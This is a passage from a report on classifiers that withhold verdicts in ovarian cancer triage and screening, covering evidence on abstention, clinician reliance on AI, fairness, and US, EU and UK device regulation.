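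A cap on the overall number of abstentions can also affect women with and without cancer very differently. Guan and colleagues compared two methods on public data sets, including one on shellfish in which 8% of cases were positive. One method capped abstentions at 30% overall and weighted both kinds of error equally. It abstained on 73% of the positive cases and correctly classified only 26% of the rest. Their own method capped abstentions at 30% for positive and negative cases separately. It abstained on 28% of the positive cases and correctly classified 83% of the rest. Abstaining on most cancers would not be harmful if the fallback detected them, but the hospital would then rely on the fallback to find cancer and get little from the classifier.

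In triage, an abstention band chosen by weighing the consequences of each decision can refer far more women than experts can scan. In ROCkeTS, 354 of the 617 women with an ADNEX result had a predicted risk of 3% or more. Only 46 of the 617 had ovarian cancer, so if the predictions were accurate, few women had a predicted risk above 80%. Abstaining between 2.2% and 80% would therefore send about half the women for an expert's scan, and few hospitals have enough experts for that.

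If the hospital cannot scan everyone in the band, the women closest to the single threshold should have priority. At that threshold, a risk of 10%, either verdict has an expected cost of 0.9, so a scan with a cost of 0.2 reduces the total by 0.7. At the edges of the band, a scan gives no reduction. The hospital can find the right narrower band by raising R in the formula until it can scan everyone who remains in it. Raising R from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, narrows the band to between 5.6% and 50%. Women with risks between 2.2% and 5.6% would then get a negative verdict without a scan, and those between 50% and 80% would go straight to a surgeon.

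## Whether abstention helps patients

An abstention band shows a hospital when withholding a verdict is worthwhile, provided that the hospital's assumptions about errors and costs are right. The argument that abstention helps real patients has five premises:

1. The classifier is least confident about the patients it would misjudge.
2. The fallback costs less than the errors it prevents.
3. The fallback does better than the classifier on those same patients.
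4. Doctors respond sensibly to a withheld verdict.
5. The extra tests and the remaining errors do not fall unfairly on some groups.

Most direct tests of these premises concern other organs, so applying their results to ovarian cancer takes some guesswork.

### Whether low confidence picks out the errors

A classifier's confidence helps predict its errors, but less well when the classifier meets unfamiliar equipment. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, trained five networks to tell normal from abnormal images of the digestive tract and averaged their outputs. The AUC was 0.994 when the test images were a random sample of the same collection. They then imitated a change of equipment by training on 837 images of one resolution and testing on 5,909 images of other resolutions. The AUC fell to 0.723, probably in part because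 the training set was small.

In this harder test, the networks classified 68% of the images correctly. When they classified only the quarter they were most confident about, accuracy rose to 85%. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to specificity, which rose from 84.5% to 98.5%. Sensitivity rose by at least as much, but it started far lower and reached only 61% on that quarter of the images.

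The published rates imply that about 18% of the images the networks confidently called normal were abnormal. Without abstention the figure was about 32%, so abstention helped, but an 18% error rate does not support the paper's conclusion that abstention reliably picks out normal cases. Abnormalities are much rarer in screening, so a smaller share of the normal verdicts would be wrong there. But at the same sensitivity, the networks would still miss 39% of the abnormalities on which they gave a verdict.

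When one wrong and one correct prediction were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Recalibration made the probabilities much more accurate, but the researchers' preferred method does not change which images the networks abstain on. Abstention worked best in the easier test, where it was least needed, and the most confident quarter of predictions there contained no errors.

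Abstention looks more useful in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut, 2026). They trained three networks to outline liver tumours on CT scans of 103 patients and tested them on patients from other hospitals, including one group of 118. The best network failed completely on 34 of the 118. Its 35 least confident outlines included 28 of these failures, so withholding them left six among the other 83 patients.

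The withheld cases mostly involved small tumours. Their median tumour volume was 1.9 millilitres, the size of a ball about 1.5 centimetres across, compared with 27 millilitres among the cases the network kept. Only two of the 103 patients in the training data had less than 5 millilitres of tumour, while almost a third of the 118 did.

Abstention could help with early ovarian cancer by passing small tumours to a radiologist, but the rule used in this study would not suit screening. In 22 of the 35 withheld cases the network had marked no tumour, and the researchers assigned those cases a confidence of zero. That works when every patient in the study has a tumour, because a blank outline must be a failure. In screening, a blank outline is correct for nearly everyone, so withholding every blank would send almost every woman to the fallback. If blanks were accepted instead, those 22 patients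 would have been cleared. OvaWatch has the same problem because it gave some cancers very low scores, and only an abstention band that reached almost to the bottom of the scale would have included them.

The three networks also differed in how reliable their confidence was. One network marked the wrong place in the cases where it failed completely, yet its highest tumour probability in those cases averaged about 98%. A confidence threshold set to keep 70% of this network's cases from one source kept only 41% of cases from another. The threshold carried over fairly well for the other two networks.

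The best evidence in favour of abstention comes from breast screening. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study of 41,469 mammography exams, half used to set thresholds and half to test the strategy. The software's result was used when its confidence was high, and two radiologists read the other exams as usual. The software decided 38% of exams alone. The strategy would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 if two radiologists had read every exam, and the share of women recalled for more tests barely changed. The software's AUC was 0.96 on the high-confidence exams and 0.87 on the rest.

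This result supports the premise in a screening population and with the right kind of cancers. But both halves of the data came from the same screening programme in Utrecht, so the study did not test whether the result holds at a different hospital. Breast cancer was present in about nine of every 1,000 exams, roughly 13 times the rate of ovarian cancer in UKCTOCS, so a study of ovarian cancer would need far more women to show the same thing.

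### What the fallback costs

When the model abstained in the Dutch study, the exam went to the double reading that every woman would otherwise have had. This approach could therefore only reduce radiologists' work, and it cut the number of exams they had to read by 38%. Ovarian screening has no such reading to fall back on, so each abstention adds a test that the woman would not otherwise have.

The value of ROCA's repeat tests in UKCTOCS depends on what doctors would otherwise have done. The repeats were well worth doing if the alternative was to operate on every woman with a raised risk. If the alternative was to send these women home until the following year, ROCA added about 220 tests for each cancer among them, and the benefit of finding those cancers sooner is uncertain.

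Repeat tests can also cause anxiety, which workload figures leave out. In UKCTOCS, the women who became anxious were those who had more intensive testing. A hospital should be wary of a classifier that abstains too often. At the setting Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues report, experts would still have to read three quarters of the images, and the classifier would confidently miss some cancers in the other quarter.

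### Whether the fallback does better on the hard cases

A needle biopsy can usually settle doubt about a breast lump, but surgeons avoid puncturing a suspicious ovary. Only removing the ovary would settle the question, and the fallback after a model abstains is supposed to avoid that operation. The doctor can order a repeat blood test, an expert's scan or an MRI instead, but the result will also be uncertain.

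Such tests may also perform poorly on the same patients. In ROCkeTS, the Risk of Malignancy Index did worse on cancers that the simple rules could not classify than on the others. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), found a similar overlap. When wrong advice from the software misled examiners, they were less confident and the software's output was often unstable.

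A second algorithm is a particularly weak fallback. Kutlu and colleagues found that three networks built on different principles failed on largely the same patients. The networks' scores were strongly correlated across patients, even after allowing for tumour size, and averaging the three was no better than using the best one alone.

A common approach, called learning to defer, is for a classifier to abstain when a human would do better, not simply when it is unsure. Researchers train a second model, the rejector, on past cases that have both the classifier's answers and the doctors', and it assigns each new case to the classifier or a doctor. In 2023, Google researchers and their partners presented CoDoC, a system of this kind. In calculations from stored British breast-screening readings, it cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%,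 but no doctor had worked with the system.

Later work has been less encouraging. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, note that most research in the field simulates the human answers. They used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays for 14 conditions, merging several radiologists into one composite reader. The AI was right 92.0% of the time and the composite reader 91.9%. Choosing between the two for each case gave 92.0% accuracy, no better than the AI alone.

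Sun and colleagues then gave the rejector a third option, passing the case to a radiologist who could see the AI's answer. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to radiologists. This is weaker evidence for showing the AI's output than it appears, because the rejector did just as well when its only input was the name of the condition. It had evidently learned which reader was best for each condition, not which patients were difficult. An ovarian clinic looks for one condition, so such a rule would send every woman to the same reader.

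The closest ovarian evidence comes from the ultrasound triage simulation. In that simulation, the network alone was about as accurate as the triage process that called in experts, so it is unclear how much the experts added on the disputed masses.

When a model abstains, the fallback is more likely to help the patient if it measures something new. Rereading the same scan gives only a second opinion, whereas a repeat CA125 test 12 weeks later can show whether the level is rising. But the wait gives a fast-growing cancer time to spread.

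### How doctors respond to a withheld verdict

Simulations of abstention usually assume that a doctor who gets no verdict from the software decides as she would have without it. The Dutch study in effect assumed this, since it reused readings that radiologists had made years earlier. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* warns that simulations cannot fully predict what readers do once they see an AI's opinion. In that study, 22 readers settled real disagreements with the AI, and sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two human readers.

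In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly. They gave 259 American clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The clinicians judged three cases unaided and then six with an AI that scored each possible cause. For some clinicians, the AI showed all its predictions. For the others, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions. The table covers only the predictions the researchers had marked for withholding.

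| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Absent conditions treated | Present conditions left untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's predictions, nearly all wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral prevented the unnecessary treatments that wrong advice had caused, but none of the missed treatments. In ovarian triage, a missed treatment corresponds to a missed cancer, which is usually a worse error than unnecessary treatment. The result is also a best case for the abstention rule, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, and a real classifier would let some through.

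Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The causes the AI did score may also have come to mind more easily. That explanation applies less to an ovarian mass, where there is often a single question. Clinicians always saw the unaided cases first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had not used such software before and by 2 points among the 78 who had. This suggests that practice helps, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the comparison was exploratory.

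The experiment tested only abstention that leaves the clinician to decide alone. An abstention band with a fixed fallback leaves the clinician less to decide. A message such as "no verdict: book an expert scan within two weeks" should be harder to mistake for reassurance, but no one seems to have tested whether that wording prevents the mistake.

The main reason to withhold doubtful verdicts is that doctors tend to follow them even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of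 the next 40 were wrong. The experiment therefore shows how much wrong suggestions can reduce accuracy once radiologists trust the AI, but not how often this happens in practice.

Physicians also rely on wrong advice from language models. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model's help. When a physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. A supporting citation cut that figure from 92% to 35%, though it also made physicians much more willing to accept correct advice. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, treat disuse, meaning too little reliance on AI, as a problem alongside misuse. Abstention can prevent some misuse, but it does not address disuse.

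### Who bears the burden

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) first showed clearly that abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. In one of its five data sets, a language task, the classifier was right 65% of the time in the worst-served group and 77% in the next-worst. When it answered only half the cases, those figures rose to 75% and 95%, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. In another data set, of photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the classifier abstained more.

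Their medical example was fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often drain the fluid with a tube, and a network can learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, and can rule out fluid with high confidence in these patients, who may still need a diagnosis. As the network abstained more, its accuracy on the worst-served group rose slightly at some settings and fell at others.

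Abstention may also fail to help women with rarer ovarian cancers. A classifier trained mainly on high-grade serous tumours might return a confident negative result, instead of abstaining, for a woman whose tumour releases little CA125 or HE4.

One remedy is to train classifiers to be about equally accurate in every group before any abstention. When Jones and colleagues did this, abstaining improved accuracy in every group. The method needs training data that record who belongs to which group, and hospitals may not know the relevant groups in advance. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a rule that also withholds predictions that look discriminatory, which narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups on data about reoffending. However, *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that researchers usually check fairness only for broad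 groups and overlook smaller groups within them. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the standard tests in medical imaging examine either fairness or deferral, but not both together.

Some groups of women may also get more of the extra tests than others. In the Dutch study, the software's predictions were more often uncertain for younger women with dense breasts. This did them no obvious harm, because two radiologists read their images, as happens now for all women. In an ovarian clinic, the same pattern could mean more appointments, longer waits and more time off work for one group.

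A hospital should compare missed cancers, needless operations and delays between groups rather than aim for equal abstention rates, because if more women in one group truly have an intermediate risk, more of them should have the scan. This comparison requires a lot of data. Estimating a sensitivity of about 85% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 50 cancers in each group. If a group makes up a tenth of patients at a clinic where 5% of masses are malignant, the clinic would need nearly 10,000 patients in total to see that many cancers in the group.

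### The case for always showing the risk

The opposing view is that a classifier should show every woman's calibrated risk, with a warning when the estimate is unreliable, and leave the decision to her and her doctor.

The best argument for showing the risk instead of abstaining is that abstention withholds useful information. If the model abstains between 2.2% and 80%, a woman with a 5% risk and a woman with a 75% risk both get "no verdict". The first might reasonably choose to wait, particularly if she hopes to have children, and the second might want to see a cancer surgeon that week. A doctor who can see the risk can still send both for an expert's scan, just as she could if the model had abstained. The limits of the band also reflect someone else's view of how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless operation, and the patient may feel differently.

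Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare withholding uncertain predictions with showing them under a yellow warning flag, using credit and criminal sentencing as examples. They argue that abstention means some people's cases are decided with the software's help and others' without it, and that groups with less training data go without more often. They consider the warning easier to defend under British equality law because everyone goes through the same process. They do not claim that it leads to better decisions, and they cite evidence that when lenders overrule a model, most of their overrides are no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage.

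The obvious objection is that doctors may rely too much on the software, but the experiments on this do not quite test the use of calibrated risks. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a definite category that was wrong. A calibrated risk of 12% leaves open whether a particular woman has cancer, and it may give a doctor more room for her own judgement, though this is uncertain. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with risk estimates for breast images, some of them misleading. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong estimate. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found one study in which showing the software's certainty improved diagnosis overall but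 made it worse when the software was highly certain.

A harder objection to always showing the risk is that a calibrated risk is not always available. The 24-year-old with an unusual mass had a predicted risk of 50%, but it rested on four similar patients, who support only a range of 7% to 93%. A classifier developed without data from pregnant women can't give a pregnant woman even a range. Withholding the number from these two patients loses very little information, whereas withholding a well-supported risk of 12% from a woman with a common kind of mass loses a good deal. The case for always showing the risk is therefore strong when a classifier abstains because the risk is middling, but weak when it abstains because it lacks data.

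### What would decide between them

The dispute combines two choices, whether the doctor sees the risk and whether an intermediate risk automatically triggers the fallback. A trial in triage could separate their effects by randomly assigning clinics to three arms that use the same classifier. In the first, the software would hide intermediate risks and book an expert's scan. In the second, it would show the risk and book the same scan. In the third, it would show the risk and leave the next step to the woman and her doctor.

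If the first two arms did equally well, hiding the number would have no benefit, and clinics should show it. If doctors in the second arm cancelled scans for women who turned out to have cancer, or operated too soon on women who did not, that would be a reason to hide it. The third arm would show whether the automatic booking matters. The researchers would need to count needless operations and cancers missed or diagnosed late, measure waiting times, and ask women whether they felt they had made the decision themselves.

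Such a trial would need about 200 women with cancer in each arm to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. At the cancer rate in the first phase of ROCkeTS, that means about 3,500 women per arm, before any allowance for differences between clinics. A screening trial would need about 286,000 per arm. A cheaper first step would be to repeat Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with ovarian masses, using stored scans and known diagnoses. This could show how examiners respond when the predicted risk is hidden or visible, but not how the extra waiting affects patients.

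### Why better sorting may not save lives

Even if all five premises held, abstention would only improve how doctors sort patients. It would reduce deaths only if the correctly sorted women were then treated earlier and earlier treatment worked better. In UKCTOCS, earlier detection did not significantly reduce deaths. The Dutch mammography study does not settle the question because it measured cancers detected, not deaths.

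By a rough calculation, even perfect sorting might have saved only three or four more lives among some 50,000 women in UKCTOCS. Blood-test screening detected 212 cancers with a sensitivity of 83.8%, so perfect sorting would have found about 41 more. The estimate assumes that the 212 detections accounted for all of the 18 or so lives apparently saved among women with high-grade serous cancer, and that the extra 41 would have saved lives at the same rate. The true number may be lower, because the cancers that screening missed may have been the fastest-growing.

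Abstention is more likely to help in triage, where a correct referral takes a woman to a specialist surgeon, but the expected benefit is still small. Perry and colleagues' estimates imply that replacing the Risk of Malignancy Index with ADNEX would prevent about one death from ovarian cancer within a year for every 900 premenopausal women, even though ADNEX found about twice as many cancers in ROCkeTS. An abstention band that changed the classification of far fewer women would probably prevent fewer deaths.

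Abstention might help women without cancer more than women who have it. In the blood-test arm of UKCTOCS, 489 women had unnecessary operations. A fallback that cleared half of them would have spared about 245 women surgery, but it would not have prevented any deaths from cancer.

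## What regulators require

In September 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised women and doctors not to use any of the available ovarian cancer screening tests. The agency regulates medical devices, which under US law include blood-test kits and some software. In its notice, *Ovarian Cancer Screening Tests* (2016), it reasoned that no test on sale could screen reliably without many inaccurate results. A false positive might lead to needless surgery, and a false negative might lead a woman with cancer to delay treatment. The fuller version of the warning named the ROCA test, which Abcodia had begun selling in the United States.

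The FDA was especially concerned about women with BRCA variants or a family history of ovarian cancer. A normal test result does not lower such a woman's risk of developing cancer later, but it might lead her to delay surgery that would reduce that risk. The FDA told doctors that testing high-risk women without symptoms had no proven benefit, and suggested referring these women to a genetic counsellor or a gynaecological cancer specialist. Anyone who wants to sell Tu-stroma to BRCA carriers will have to answer the same objection.

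The FDA's 2016 warning is advice, not a ban, and has no stated end date. It covered "currently offered" tests, so a newer test has to be judged on its own evidence. The FDA's case is now stronger because UKCTOCS later found no significant fall in deaths, even after 16 years.

### Intended use and the tests for a known mass

Regulators authorise a test for an intended use, which specifies who should be tested and what decision the result should inform. If a blood test is authorised for women with a known mass, the company selling it is not allowed to promote it for screening, because the evidence for the test came only from women with masses.

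The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most AI devices are in class II, for moderate risk. They usually reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route instead, and high-risk devices need full premarket approval.

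Two blood-test scores for ovarian masses, OVA1 and ROMA, are class II devices. OVA1, from Vermillion (now Aspira), combines measurements of five proteins. *ROMA (HE4 EIA + ARCHITECT CA 125 II)*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the clearance record, lists ROMA as class II.

The FDA's *Ovarian Adnexal Mass Assessment Score Test System* (2011) sets out what companies must address to sell a score for assessing ovarian masses. The woman must have a mass, be due for surgery and not yet have seen a cancer surgeon. The score helps decide who should perform the planned operation. Her doctor should refer her to a cancer surgeon if either the doctor's own assessment or the score suggests cancer, so the score can only add referrals. This means that a falsely low score cannot overrule a doctor's suspicion, but also that the score cannot spare a woman without cancer a referral her doctor thinks necessary.

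The FDA feared that doctors would use the scores for other purposes. *Medical Devices; Ovarian Adnexal Mass Assessment Score Test System; Labeling* (2011) required a boxed warning against using the test for screening, as a stand-alone diagnostic test, or to decide whether to operate. The warning must appear in all labelling, advertising and promotional material. The requirement remains in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

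### Whether the FDA requires calibration

The calibration section of the 2011 guidance covers the samples of known concentration that laboratories use to set up their instruments. The nearest requirement for predicted risks is that companies reporting a numerical score must show that the probability of cancer rises, or falls, steadily with the score. This tests the order of the risks but not their size, so ADNEX could meet the requirement even in a group of women whose risks it clearly underestimated.

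The FDA also asks for the percentage of women who had cancer, with confidence intervals, for each combination of score result and doctor's assessment. From these figures, doctors can learn the average risk among women in the study who had a positive score, but not how accurate one woman's predicted risk is.

In January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asked developers to explain how they set any thresholds and to say whether they had calibrated the output. It also listed calibration analysis among the methods that "prognostic" decision-support tools may need. A developer could argue that this item does not apply to ovarian triage, which estimates whether a woman has cancer now. The draft is not binding, and an FDA agenda places the final version on the B-list, for lower-priority guidance.

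The FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). Other FDA guidance issued three weeks later still referred developers to the withdrawn document.

### How to count an abstention

The FDA's clearest advice on abstention is in its nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The FDA considers it inappropriate to discard equivocal results when calculating accuracy, because this is likely to bias the estimates. One option it offers is to report accuracy twice, counting equivocal results first as positive and then as negative, though it accepts that this may not suit every test. It also asks for separate counts of equivocal results among patients with and without the disease.

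For ovarian mass scores, the 2011 guidance also requires the company to explain how it set the limits of any "equivocal zone" (an abstention band) and to justify what happens to women whose scores fall within it. The label must include instructions on what to do next, such as repeating the test.

The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, part of a reporting guideline for researchers, gives an example of a harsher method. It counts an indeterminate result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. This gives the lowest possible sensitivity and specificity, which fairly describe the classifier alone but are too harsh if the fallback works well.

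In its 2007 guidance, the FDA reserves the word "specificity" for results in people in the intended-use population who do not have the disease, which would change how some studies in this field describe their results. For example, Ban and colleagues' comparison group was healthy, so a company could not present their figure as the specificity of a triage test.

### Changing a threshold after clearance

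The FDA normally reviews a device as it stands on one date. Under its 510(k) regulation, a manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The regulation does not mention action thresholds or abstention bands. But moving either changes some women's results, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that the change was insignificant.

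Since 2022, American law has let manufacturers seek approval for some changes to a device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes each planned change and how it will test the result. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives advice on writing a plan for AI. A plan could reasonably cover a narrower abstention band, but not the conversion of a triage test into a screening test, because that would be a new intended use.

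A manufacturer could instead validate several thresholds before applying to the regulator. The draft AI guidance covers devices that users can set to one of several "pre-defined operating points". A hospital could then choose a threshold of, say, 3%, 10% or 15%, each supported by evidence.

### Software that may not need clearance

Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, gives the agency's reading of the law, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces it. To fall outside the definition, software must meet four conditions:

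1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test instrument.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result in a patient's record.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not issue a specific diagnosis or instruction.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of its recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

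In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to the third condition. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. In the public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff gave the example of software that predicts heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood result. The table applies the conditions to the kinds of tool used for ovarian cancer.

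| Tool | What it analyses | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound networks | Medical images | Device |
| DNA-fragment tests | Patterns in DNA sequences | Device |
| ROCA | A series of CA125 results | Unclear |
| ADNEX used as a calculator | Age, CA125 and features recorded by an examiner | Possibly free of FDA enforcement |
| Health-record models | Diagnoses and results in the record | Depends on whether the doctor can see the reasons for a score |

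ROCA's regulatory status is unclear because it depends on whether its CA125 tests form a pattern, which the FDA defines as repeated measurements of a signal. The FDA treats software that analyses a day's readings of troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, as a device. But it also says that physiological measurements taken at separate clinic visits generally do not form a pattern by themselves, and ROCA's tests are weeks or months apart.

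ADNEX resembles the heart-disease example, but the relaxed policy fits it poorly when a woman's risk is intermediate, since a scan, surgery or monitoring might each be appropriate. The FDA has also required clearance for a calculator that only combines two laboratory results. Innolitics' *ROMA Calculation Tool Using Elecsys Assays* shows that this tool is in class II. The developer of a similar calculator would be wise to ask the FDA before relying on the exemption.

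If software is exempt, the FDA does not check its calibration, its abstentions or later changes to its thresholds. The agency does recommend telling doctors how the developer validated the software and warning them when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. Such a warning could prompt a doctor to disregard the result, even if the software does not abstain.

### Laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and runs. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase in device requirements for these tests. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, holding that Congress had not given the agency this power, and the FDA formally withdrew it that September.

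Laboratories must still follow federal quality rules known as CLIA, which require them to establish that their tests measure accurately and consistently, but not that the results help patients. CLIA does not require calibrated risks or set a method for counting indeterminate results in a claim about cancer detection. A laboratory that changes its cut-off must do its own check of the modified test, but does not need FDA clearance.

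Aspira sells OvaWatch as a laboratory-developed test, so it can offer the test without FDA review of the study in which OvaWatch missed six of ten cancers. It can also market OvaWatch as an aid in deciding whether surgery can wait, a use that the boxed warning on Aspira's older test, OVA1, rules out.

### An imagined submission

Suppose a company develops a classifier that uses several blood proteins and abstains on 15% of women. That rate is realistic, since the simple rules were inconclusive for 120 of the 799 women in the study by Sundar and colleagues. The company wants to sell the classifier for women with a mass who are due for surgery, so it can apply through the 510(k) route and compare it with OVA1 or ROMA.

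The company tests the final version on 1,000 women whose samples it did not use for training. Pathologists find cancer in 160 of them. The classifier abstains on 150 women, 40 with cancer and 110 without. Among the others, it detects 108 of 120 cancers and correctly clears 657 of 730 women without cancer. The company wants to advertise 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but the figures depend on how it counts the abstentions.

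| Treatment of the 150 abstentions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% (108 of 120) | 90% (657 of 730) |
| Counted as positive | 92.5% (148 of 160) | 78% (657 of 840) |
| Counted as negative | 67.5% (108 of 160) | 91% (767 of 840) |
| Counted as errors | 67.5% (108 of 160) | 78% (657 of 840) |

Under the 2007 guidance, the company should not rely on the first row. It could report the second and third rows together, but a doctor needs to know which applies to her patient, and that depends on what happens after an abstention. The second row applies if every abstention leads to a referral, and the third applies if the woman stays with her local surgeon.

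The company must also show that the score adds something to the doctor's own assessment. Suppose the doctors in the study suspected cancer in 112 of the 160 women who had it and in 168 of the 840 who did not. Under the FDA's rule, all 280 of these women are referred whatever the score, so the classifier's abstentions on 50 of them do not affect their referral. The other 100 abstentions were for women whose doctors thought the mass was benign, and 12 of these women had cancer.

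| Rule for referral | Cancers referred | Women without cancer referred | PPV | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's assessment alone | 112 | 168 | 40% | 93.3% |
| Doctor or score, no referral for abstention alone | 140 | 222 | 39% | 96.9% |
| Doctor or score, referral for every abstention | 152 | 310 | 33% | 98.5% |

The FDA requires a statistically and clinically significant rise in negative predictive value, and any fall in positive predictive value (PPV) must be clinically acceptable. Both versions of the test would probably meet the statistical requirement in a study of this size. Referring every patient for whom the test abstains finds 12 more cancers and adds 88 needless referrals, or about seven for each extra cancer found. That is worthwhile at a 10% action threshold, where up to nine needless referrals per cancer are acceptable. The FDA sets no fixed limit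 on the loss of PPV, so the company would have to argue that this trade-off is acceptable.

The company must also show a benefit separately in women before menopause and in women after it. Fewer of the younger women will have cancer, so that group may determine how large the study must be. If the fallback is an expert's scan, neither abstention row is enough, and the company should follow the women through the scan and report how many cancers the scan found.

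Because of measurement error, a woman whose score is close to the edge of the abstention band could get a verdict from one blood sample and an abstention from the next. The FDA asks for repeated measurements, ideally at three laboratories, including samples with scores near each cut-off. It also suggests a simulation in which the company takes a pair of protein levels, adds random errors of the size its instruments make, recalculates the score, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. The company does the same for other pairs, because two women with the same score can have very different protein levels, and one woman's score may be much less stable than the other's. The company should check both edges of its abstention band.

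Suppose the test is cleared and hospitals complain that it abstains too often. The company wants to narrow the abstention band so that the test abstains on 8% of women, giving a verdict to another 70 in every 1,000. The company would probably need a new clearance unless the FDA had already authorised a plan that covers this change. The plan would have to specify the possible new limits, the data for testing them and the lowest acceptable accuracy.

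If the same company wanted to screen women without a known mass, it could not use OVA1 or ROMA as its comparison. It would need the De Novo route or premarket approval, and a new study in women without masses.

### The European Union

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation covers ultrasound software and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers blood tests. Software that informs a diagnosis is class IIa or higher, and at least class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to surgery or seriously harm the patient. Software for ovarian triage would therefore probably be class IIb or III. Blood tests for the screening, diagnosis or staging of cancer are class C, the second-highest of four. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in all these classes. The regulations have applied since 2021 and 2022 respectively, but some older products have until the end of 2027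 or 2028 to comply.

ADNEX began as a published research model. Sundar and colleagues note that it now counts as a medical device, with the company Gynaia as its manufacturer. Its intended purpose therefore matters legally as well as medically.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Manufacturers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state in the instructions how they measured it. They must explain the system's limits and give users enough information to interpret its output. They must also design it so that a person can oversee it, recognise the danger of relying on it too much, and override it. A doctor may find it hard to oversee a system that shows only "no verdict", so it would help if manufacturers had the system give its reason for abstaining.

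As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply them from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028, and in December 2025 it proposed removing most of the Act's direct requirements for medical devices. Manufacturers should check the amended law before planning around either date. The Act may also not cover some products. ADNEX, for example, is a regression model, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some established uses of regression from the definition of AI.

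### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still bases its device rules on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU law, while Northern Ireland applies the newer EU regulations. Britain also accepts many products that carry the EU's CE mark. The older rules put much diagnostic software in the lowest class and let manufacturers declare for themselves that many blood tests comply, so a product could face less outside scrutiny in Britain than in the EU. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties in Britain to monitor their products after sale.

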